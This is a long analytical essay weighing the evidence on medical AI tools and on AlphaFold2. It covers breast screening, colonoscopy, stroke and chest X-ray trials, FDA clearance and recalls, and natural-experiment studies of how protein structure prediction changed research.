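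In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and may discuss the difficult ones. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and programmes are short of radiologists. An AI tool can reduce the work by sorting the mammograms so that only suspicious ones get two readings. It can also mark suspicious areas for a radiologist to check.

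The tool can also serve as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

A few tools work without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in diagnosis, describes a system that checks people with diabetes for eye damage. In a study of 900 patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. The study did not test whether fewer patients lost their sight.

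### The MASAI trial

Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in a breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

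*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found and reading workload come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
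| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They make up around 30 per cent of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers at screening would offer little reassurance if interval cancers also rose. The interval cancer rate is therefore a better guide to patient benefit than the number of cancers found at screening, but it is still a surrogate for deaths.

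The researchers designed MASAI to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening. They decided in advance to call it "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and AI-supported screening passed because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20.

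Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) described the same result as a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, whereas HealthDay (2026) called the rate "noninferior". HealthDay's description is more accurate. The best single estimate is a 12 per cent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The groups had about 53,000 women each and differed by 11 interval cancers (82 against 93), which could easily be chance.

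If the difference is real, the number of women who must have AI-supported screening to avoid one interval cancer is

$$\frac{1}{0.00176 - 0.00155} \approx 4{,}800$$

The confidence interval ranges from one interval cancer prevented for about every 1,600 women screened with AI to one additional interval cancer for about every 3,200. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a 12 per cent difference.

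The increase in cancers found at screening is much less likely to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent before the next screening. Radiologists would have found some of them at that screening, and for these AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case treating them did more harm than good.

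The higher sensitivity has the same weakness. Researchers calculate it by dividing the cancers found at screening by all cancers, including interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} = 80.5\%$$

Detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a deadly one. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers detected would have raised sensitivity from about 74 to 78 per cent.

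An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel thinks points to a real benefit. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 against 59). These results are encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, and MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women had treatment they didn't need.

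Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31 per cent. Unless AI can detect signs that people can't see, it could prevent at most about a third of interval cancers. Preventing the rest would require a different kind of scan or more frequent screening.

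The clearest benefit in MASAI is the reduced workload. Readings fell by 44 per cent, from 200 to about 112 for every 100 women, so roughly one mammogram in eight got a second reading. The radiologists found no fewer cancers, and specificity stayed the same. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, lead author Jessie Gommers said radiologists could use the time for other work, which might shorten waiting times. That would be a gain even if AI prevented no deaths from breast cancer.

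Other programmes may not get the same results. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

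### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any growths, called polyps. Most polyps that can turn into cancer are adenomas. As the doctor works, AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

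In randomised trials, AI tools that flag polyps during colonoscopy raised the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous). Sánchez reports a rate of 54.8 per cent with the tool and 40.4 per cent without it in a trial with 685 patients, and 29.1 against 20.3 per cent in another with 1,058. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

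The detection rate is a plausible surrogate, because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. But that link comes from comparing doctors. A careful doctor probably finds more adenomas of all sizes, whereas the gain in the trial of 685 patients was concentrated in those under 10 mm. The same rise in the detection rate may therefore prevent fewer cancers when it comes from software. The software also leads doctors to remove more low-risk polyps. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a 39 per cent increase in the removal of one such type, which adds cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

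Results from everyday practice have been weaker. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite two earlier studies, one a randomised trial, in which the software did not help experienced doctors in routine work. Their own study covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm, excluding the tiny ones that matter least. Inexperienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI and 39.5 per cent with it. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed (28.3 per cent before and 26.7 per cent with AI).

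The Norwegian study was not randomised, since every doctor worked first without the software and then with it. Still, it suggests that the software mainly helps beginners. It is not known whether the software prevents any cancers. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* cites ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, as a way to find out.

### Stroke

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot through a thin tube, but the treatment works less well the longer it is delayed. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for these blockages on brain scans. It sends an alert to the stroke team's phones within minutes and lets them view the scan and exchange messages.

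Four hospitals in the Houston area started using the software one after another, in an order the researchers chose at random, except that the main teaching hospital went last. Treatment typically began about 100 minutes after arrival, and among the 243 patients it began 11 minutes sooner with the software than without it. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the AI from that of the shared messages, which may have helped just as much.

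The results for patients are inconclusive. After 90 days, 42 per cent of patients treated with the software in use could live independently, compared with 32 per cent of the others, but in so small a trial that gap could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31 per cent without the software to 13 per cent with it. An 11-minute difference seems unlikely to have such a large effect, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation for the fall. Patients treated with the software in use also had fewer blockages in the brain's main supply artery and fewer serious bleeds, though chance could explain both differences.

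A Chinese trial with nearly 90 times as many patients as the Houston trial did find a benefit for patients, but its tool covered more than imaging. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomly assigned 77 hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients to usual care or to a system that supports decisions about stroke treatment. Patients in hospitals with the system had fewer new strokes and other vascular events over the next three months.

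### Chest X-rays

For many people with lung cancer, the first test is a chest X-ray. If it looks suspicious, the next step is usually a more detailed computed tomography (CT) scan. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a tool that marks abnormal areas on the X-ray and moves suspicious cases to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of using AI to decide which X-rays should be read first. The researchers randomly switched AI prioritisation on or off each day in five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff.

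| Median time from X-ray | Queue-jumping on | Queue-jumping off |
|---|---|---|
| To radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

The tool made reports faster, but patients did not get their scans, diagnoses or treatment significantly sooner, and doctors did not catch the cancers at an earlier stage. The 13 hours saved made little difference because the next step takes weeks. In England, the median wait for a chest CT was 15 days in April 2025. National guidance recommends a CT on the same day as the X-ray in suspicious cases, but only 172 patients in the trial had one.

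An earlier trial by members of the same team cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI. Radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, reported on them immediately and sent patients with suspicious results straight to a CT scan. The reduction came from reorganising care, and no improvement in the AI's accuracy would have achieved it in LungIMPACT.

The tool may still be useful for finding cancers. Radiologists in both groups had its results, so the trial didn't test this directly. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist's report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found an abnormality. Following up every such flag would be expensive, though. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI's and the radiologist's findings differed, and 81 per cent needed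 no action.

### Reliance and loss of skill

A doctor who gets used to a tool may do worse when it is wrong or absent. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the researchers supplied wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers.

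An AI system can also mislead staff by failing to flag a cancer. In one study, ten British radiology staff found 71 per cent of certain cancers when they worked alone, but only 39 per cent when they worked with an AI system that had missed those cancers. The study was small and included far more AI errors than staff would see in a normal clinic.

Neither experiment shows that doctors lose skill over time. The main evidence for that comes from four centres in Poland, where 19 experienced doctors began to use AI for some of their colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example if doctors tended to use AI for those they thought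 most likely to have polyps.

Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors found polyps after the Norwegian clinics removed the AI software. Experienced doctors found them in 27.2 per cent of patients, close to their original 28.3 per cent. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, mainly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few procedures in this last phase. The inexperienced doctors had not learned much from using AI, and the experienced ones had not become clearly worse.

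These studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark polyps. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades after the software is removed. Their study also did not count polyps under 5 mm, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas. The statistical ranges overlap too. For the change in the odds of finding an adenoma, the Polish range is a fall of 11 to 47 per cent, and the Norwegian range for experienced doctors runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise.

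A lasting loss of skill would matter most for doctors who never learn to work without the tool. No study here followed such doctors. A hospital could limit the risk by having staff do some procedures unaided and tracking their results, which would also show whether the tool still helps.

### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA authorises most medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and only 3 through premarket approval.

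The first route lets gaps in the evidence build up. Suppose a company gets clearance for software that marks lung nodules by showing that it agrees with radiologists on 300 old scans. A second company then shows that its program performs about as well as the first, and a third compares its own with the second. All three can be sold even though nobody has tested whether any of them helps patients.

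The 510(k) route was not designed for AI. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization* counts 47,712 devices of all kinds that reached the US market through 510(k) or De Novo between 2005 and 2024, of which 99.6 per cent used 510(k). The route suits a new model of an old instrument, whose effects doctors already understand, better than it suits diagnostic software, because two programs with similar accuracy on old scans may affect doctors' decisions differently.

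### The 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for public evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of these devices, 1,059 were in radiology.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
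| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Test of patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Only three of the radiology devices had a registered trial. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another surrogate, 32 had company sponsors, and nine had fewer than 100 participants. The count of three tests of patient outcomes includes any test, whatever its result, so it doesn't show how many succeeded.

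Three is almost certainly an undercount of all outcome trials. The researchers found trials mainly through registry numbers in the FDA's clearance documents, which can't list trials that began later. Their count includes no trial held only in one country outside the United States, so it seems to leave out MASAI, although the FDA has cleared Transpara. LungIMPACT is in a registry they didn't search. They acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' private ones.

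Other counts find more evidence because they define it more loosely. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 505 of 903 AI devices had some study of clinical performance when the FDA cleared them. MedTech Dive describes an analysis of 292 devices with validation data, of which 148 had prospective studies and 22 randomised trials. Many devices therefore have some evidence of accuracy, but few have evidence that they improve patient outcomes.

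The public documents often contain too little information for a hospital to judge even a device's accuracy. For the 691 devices authorised by July 2023, the FDA's summaries gave no study design in 323 cases and no demographic details of the people tested in 660. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but doctors can't use unpublished evidence to compare products. The researchers behind the larger count told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because manufacturers must also report problems to the agency.

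### Recalls

Recalls give some idea of how often devices go wrong once they are on the market. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

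The study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the vast majority of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. This alone is weak evidence that a lack of trials leads to recalls, because most of the other devices had not been through trials either. However, early recalls suggest that some faults appear quickly in ordinary use and that a modest trial before clearance might have caught them.

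Recalls are a poor measure of harm to patients, because a company may recall a device over a fault that hurt nobody, and a program that misses cancers may stay on sale if nobody notices. The reports on the 691 earlier devices included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They may leave out some harm, because a doctor who misses a tumour may never learn that the software contributed.

### Untested tools and tools that failed a test

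Most of the authorised devices have no published trial of patient outcomes, which leaves open whether they help, do nothing or cause harm. It would be wrong to count them all as failures, or to treat the number of clearances as a measure of medical progress. Some devices on the FDA's list, such as scanners that use AI to process their images, hardly need such a trial, because it may be enough to show that the images are as good as before.

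LungIMPACT tested whether using AI to reorder X-rays shortens the wait for a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis, and found no benefit. The CT result is firm, because the confidence interval rules out a reduction in waiting time of more than about 7 per cent. The diagnosis result is less certain, because only 558 patients had lung cancer. Diagnosis could have been up to 17 per cent faster or 16 per cent slower. The trial is good evidence against using AI to reorder X-rays in hospitals with long waits for CT, but not against using it to find tumours or to reorder X-rays in hospitals with spare scanners.

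The Houston trial's result on independence after a stroke is much less informative. It is compatible with the software either cutting the odds of living independently by more than half or quadrupling them, so it does not show that the software had no effect.

Untested tools can also fail without anyone noticing. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. Sánchez recounts that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they could hardly have worked out these rates themselves.

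### Why there are so few trials

Companies have little to gain from a trial that the rules don't require. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors in young AI companies focus more on FDA clearance than on evidence of benefit, and that insurers may pay for cleared devices without such evidence. A trial costs money, delays sales and may show that the product doesn't work. If the trial succeeds, competitors with similar products may benefit too.

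Payment can even get in the way of research, as it did in the Houston stroke trial. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began paying hospitals extra for this type of software in 2021, the year the trial started. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that they introduced the software hospital by hospital partly because the payment and earlier favourable studies made them reluctant to withhold it for long. Assigning individual patients would have separated the software's effect more cleanly from other changes over time.

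Trials of imaging tools are also hard to run. Hospitals use different computer systems, and staff need training. The software may also change before the results are published. In MASAI, the first participants joined in 2021 and the main result came out in 2026. If every new version needed its own trial, the evidence would lag behind the software. Regulators could instead accept a full trial of one version and require smaller checks of later ones.

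Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, followed by outcome trials of at least 2,000. Those sample sizes might be enough for a tool used on very sick patients, among whom deaths and complications are common, but they would be far too small for screening. At MASAI's rates, a trial of 2,000 women would probably have only three or four interval cancers in total, and even fewer deaths.

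Countries can also refuse to pay for AI tools until there is enough evidence. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the public health service on treatments, found too little evidence to recommend AI for reading chest X-rays. It identified LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important questions. Woznitza and colleagues later showed that one expected benefit did not appear.

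A general agent might organise trials faster or find suitable patients in hospital records, but researchers would still have to follow hundreds of thousands of women for years to learn whether AI imaging reduces deaths from breast cancer.

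## Natural experiments and publication data: what happened to research after the tools arrived

The Toner-Rodgers paper has been withdrawn, so the remaining evidence on how AI tools affect research comes from studies that compare research before and after a tool became available, or compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. The best of these studies are about AlphaFold2.

### The release of July 2021

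In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including nearly all human proteins. A year later, it expanded the database to almost every known protein. Hill and Stein (2026) treat the release as a natural experiment in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. The accuracy of the predictions had surprised biologists only months earlier, so few could have planned their work around it. Everyone got access at once, and the tool did one clearly defined job.

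It also added little to what biologists knew about proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved, but a lot to what they knew about most others. The solved proteins made up about 8 per cent of the roughly 570,000 in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts check by hand.

Hill and Stein therefore compare research on the two groups before and after the release. The solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each, so nobody would expect both groups to gain the same number of papers. A comparison of growth rates makes more sense. If $U$ is the number of papers on unsolved proteins and $S$ the number on solved ones, the estimated effect is

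$$\frac{U_{\text{after}} / U_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}} / S_{\text{before}}} - 1$$

Suppose papers on unsolved proteins rise from 200 to 220 a year, while papers on solved ones fall from 2,000 to 1,800. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.22, an estimated effect of 22 per cent.

This method, called difference-in-differences, again assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Economists can check whether they did before 2021, but some other event that year could still have affected one group more than the other. The pandemic is the obvious candidate, so Hill and Stein exclude virus proteins.

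### Laboratory work on structures

Hill and Stein found that laboratories did not slow down in solving protein structures after AlphaFold2's release in 2021, although we would expect a slowdown if predictions could replace experiments. They looked at 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024. Leading journals also kept publishing structures at the same rate. By the end of the period, over 60 per cent of deposits used data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects. They moved only slightly towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, as the average confidence score of the proteins they solved fell by only about one point out of 100.

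Some of this experimental work may be unnecessary. Hill and Stein point out that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing what they trained for. But experiments can also show a protein bound to a particular drug or partner, which AlphaFold2 was not built to predict.

AlphaFold's predictions changed how laboratories work. In molecular replacement, crystallographers solve a protein's structure by starting from a rough model, which used to come from a similar protein that had already been solved. They used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar solved structure, but by early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. At that point, laboratories reported an AlphaFold prediction as the starting model for more than half of such proteins solved this way. This is strong evidence of an effect, because the gap began to close only after AlphaFold's release and the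 laboratories themselves recorded where their models came from.

Researchers adopted AlphaFold quickly. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank up to January 2023 came with a paper that used AlphaFold. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found that about one in five new structures in 2024 came with a paper that cited AlphaFold2. These structures fit their experimental data slightly worse than others. The difference disappears among structures with equally sharp X-ray data, so scientists seem to be using the tool on harder cases rather than doing poorer work.

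*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) does find an increase in experiments, but only for well-predicted proteins relative to badly predicted ones. The study followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared them by prediction quality because nearly all of them got a prediction. A protein's coverage is the share of its amino acids with a confidence score (pLDDT) of at least 70. After the release, deposits rose 41 per cent more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage. For proteins with a structure from before 2017, the difference was 64 per cent.

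Those two figures compare proteins at the extremes of coverage. Average coverage is 87 per cent and very few proteins have none, so the estimates rely partly on extrapolation. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins, the differences are 14 and 21 per cent. The results also depend on adjustments for seven characteristics, such as a protein's length and how many structures it already had. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to changes unrelated to AlphaFold2, such as better cryo-electron microscopes, which helped most with large proteins and those in cell membranes. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the accuracy of the 41 per cent estimate depends on how well the adjustments account for those changes.

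A rise of 41 per cent need not contradict Hill and Stein's flat total. Suppose laboratories deposit 50 structures of well-predicted proteins and 50 of badly predicted ones each year, then switch to 60 and 40. The total is still 100, but the first group has grown by 20 per cent and the second has shrunk by 20 per cent, so the method gives an effect of 1.2/0.8 − 1, or 50 per cent. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because Mohnen and Gans's estimates grew each year up to 2025, while Hill and Stein's count of structures stops in early 2024.

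*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study published by the Innovation Growth Lab and funded by Google DeepMind, compares scientists instead of proteins. It found that those who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than the baseline for structural biology. Publications rose much less, by 2.5 per cent for researchers and about 5 per cent for laboratories.

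This is weaker evidence of an effect, because scientists chose whether to use the tool. A laboratory with many structures in progress has more reason to pick it up. Hill and Stein cite Yu's finding that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier careers to reduce this problem, but accept that they can't rule out differences in money or strategy. They also had to treat a citation as a sign of use, and many scientists cite a famous paper without using the tool. The 45 to 49 per cent probably includes some real effect, given what happened with molecular replacement, but we can't tell from this study how much.

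### Research on previously unsolved proteins

AlphaFold helped Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds to Bouncer, and further experiments supported this.

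Hill and Stein tested whether such cases add up to a wider increase in research by counting the papers that Swiss-Prot's curators link to each protein, leaving out those that report structures. After the release, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. The rise is 22 per cent if each protein gets an equal share of the paper. By 2024 the relative rise was 35 to 40 per cent. It appeared in research on function, disease and gene expression, among other subjects.

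The rise is in papers on unsolved proteins relative to papers on solved ones. Hill and Stein's draft of March 2026 put it at about 23 per cent, but the draft's figures imply that recorded papers fell in both groups, by about 40 per cent for solved proteins and 26 per cent for unsolved ones. Curators add papers with a delay, which probably explains much of the fall. If they add papers on little-known proteins sooner than papers on famous ones, part of the estimated effect comes from the order in which they work.

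The March draft also shows that interest in unsolved proteins was already rising slowly before the release and rose faster afterwards. In the April version, which defines the groups slightly differently, the pre-release trend is nearly flat.

Citation data also cast doubt on how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. If it caused a 22 per cent rise in papers on unsolved proteins, nearly one in five of those papers would not have been about such proteins without it. Yet by 2024, only about 2 per cent of protein papers cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Either most scientists who looked up a prediction didn't cite it, which is quite possible for a free database, or something else also drew them to these proteins. Papers on unsolved proteins did cite AlphaFold about 50 per cent more often than papers on solved ones, so the tool probably contributed to the shift.

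The database leaves out proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, so a separate test compared research on proteins below that limit with research on those just above it. Research on the proteins just above the limit grew faster. But the 2024 estimate could be anything from a doubling to a 200-fold increase, so it supports the direction of the effect and gives almost no information about its size.

Sun and colleagues reached a similar result. They used a language model to identify 248,191 papers that probably drew on structural knowledge, and checked whether the genes in each paper had an experimental structure. The share of work on genes without one had been falling for years, but it rose after 2021, and by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the old trend. In papers that mention genes but don't use structures, the decline continued. Because the two studies used different data and comparison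 groups, I would give their agreement more weight than either estimate of the effect's size.

### Early drug testing

ChEMBL, a public database, records millions of tests of whether small molecules bind to target proteins, taken from papers and patents. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in tests on previously unsolved proteins. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), an NBER summary of their paper, connects this to the bottleneck of first establishing that a protein matters in a disease, which a predicted structure doesn't show.

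The explanation is plausible. Hill and Stein are unconvinced by the alternative, that laboratories had already solved all the useful targets. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of these.

But the result is too imprecise to show that drug research failed to respond. In Hill and Stein's March draft, the estimate is a rise of about 21 per cent, almost the same as for basic research. Its 95 per cent range runs from a 5 per cent fall to a 53 per cent rise. Only 1 per cent of the proteins have any recorded test, which leaves little to compare. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret.

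Companies may be using predictions mainly for targets they already know. Mohnen and Gans found that, for fully covered proteins, follow-up structures from company laboratories rose by 248 per cent, while those from academic laboratories rose by 72 per cent. The companies started from a very low number, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

### New proteins or familiar ones

The studies disagree most about whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to explore new proteins. Mohnen and Gans found no rise in proteins getting their first experimental structure. They estimate a 31 per cent fall in the yearly chance of this happening for a fully covered protein. They also found a fall when they ran the same test as if AlphaFold2 had arrived in 2016, so part of the decline began before the tool arrived.

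The types of structure changed too. For fully covered proteins, structures showing a new shape of a known protein rose by 41 per cent, and those with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by 22 per cent. Structures that were the first from their group of related proteins fell by 49 per cent, and those with a new kind of fold fell by 62 per cent.

Sun and colleagues found almost the opposite. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group of similar proteins more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then levelled off, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change occurred among proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts confidently, and papers citing the tool covered 38 per cent more novel proteins than other papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson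 also associate the tool with more unusual structures.

| Study | Comparison | What counts as new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Unsolved and solved proteins | Other research on a protein that had no structure | Up 16 to 25% |
| Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted and badly predicted proteins | First structure of a protein, a group or a fold | No rise, or a fall |
| Sun and colleagues | The whole field before and after 2021 | First structure in a group of similar proteins | Long decline halted |
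| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Adopters and other scientists | Low similarity to known structures | More novel structures |

The studies disagree partly because they define new proteins differently. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70 per cent of their sequence, whereas Mohnen and Gans use 50 per cent. A protein that is 60 per cent identical to a solved one can therefore be new in the first study and familiar in the second. Mohnen and Gans also include only proteins that were in Swiss-Prot before 2017, which leaves out any that biologists discovered later.

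The two studies also treat the earlier decline differently. Sun and colleagues compare later results with the earlier trend, while the main estimate of Mohnen and Gans does not subtract a trend. Suppose the novel share is 70, 68, 66 and 64 per cent in the four years before a tool arrives, and stays at 64 for the next four. The average falls from 67 to 64, so a before-and-after comparison shows a decline. But if the earlier trend had continued, the later average would have been 59, so a comparison with the trend shows a gain of 5 points. This difference in method may be why the studies find effects in opposite directions, both among well-predicted proteins.

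Neither approach is clearly right. A decline can level off by itself, especially in a share that can't fall below zero, and laboratories were returning to normal after the pandemic. But ignoring a decline that was already under way can lead researchers to attribute it to the tool.

Both studies could be correct. Mohnen and Gans found that good predictions made a first structure more likely for proteins with close solved relatives, and less likely for those only distantly related to solved proteins. So laboratories may be solving more moderately new proteins and fewer very new ones. But Hill and Stein describe a third study, by Qian, in which structural biologists turned away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially those that few other scientists needed.

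It should be possible to settle most of the disagreement with public data, by applying every definition to the same structures and years, with similarity limits from 30 to 70 per cent, and reporting both numbers and shares, with and without accounting for the earlier trend. It is harder to find out whether AlphaFold2 caused the changes. Records of which predictions each laboratory consulted before choosing a protein would be much better evidence than citations.

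### The data that later tools will need

AlphaFold2 was trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank, and later tools will be trained on the structures being deposited today. Mohnen and Gans worry that a successful tool makes some of the most useful training data less attractive to collect. If AlphaFold2 already predicts a decent structure for a protein unlike those already solved, a laboratory gains less by solving it. Its predictions also make it easier to study a familiar protein in a new shape or with a drug attached.

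They express the problem as a missing reward. Let $\tau$ be the value of an experiment to later tools, and $\theta$ the share of that value that the laboratory itself receives. The laboratory then ignores

$$(1-\theta)\,\tau$$

when it chooses what to do. Suppose a follow-up experiment is worth 10 to science today and 2 to later tools, while a remote protein is worth 8 today and 6 later. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the laboratory compares 10.2 with 8.6 and chooses the follow-up. Counting everything, the remote protein would have been the better choice, by 14 to 12.

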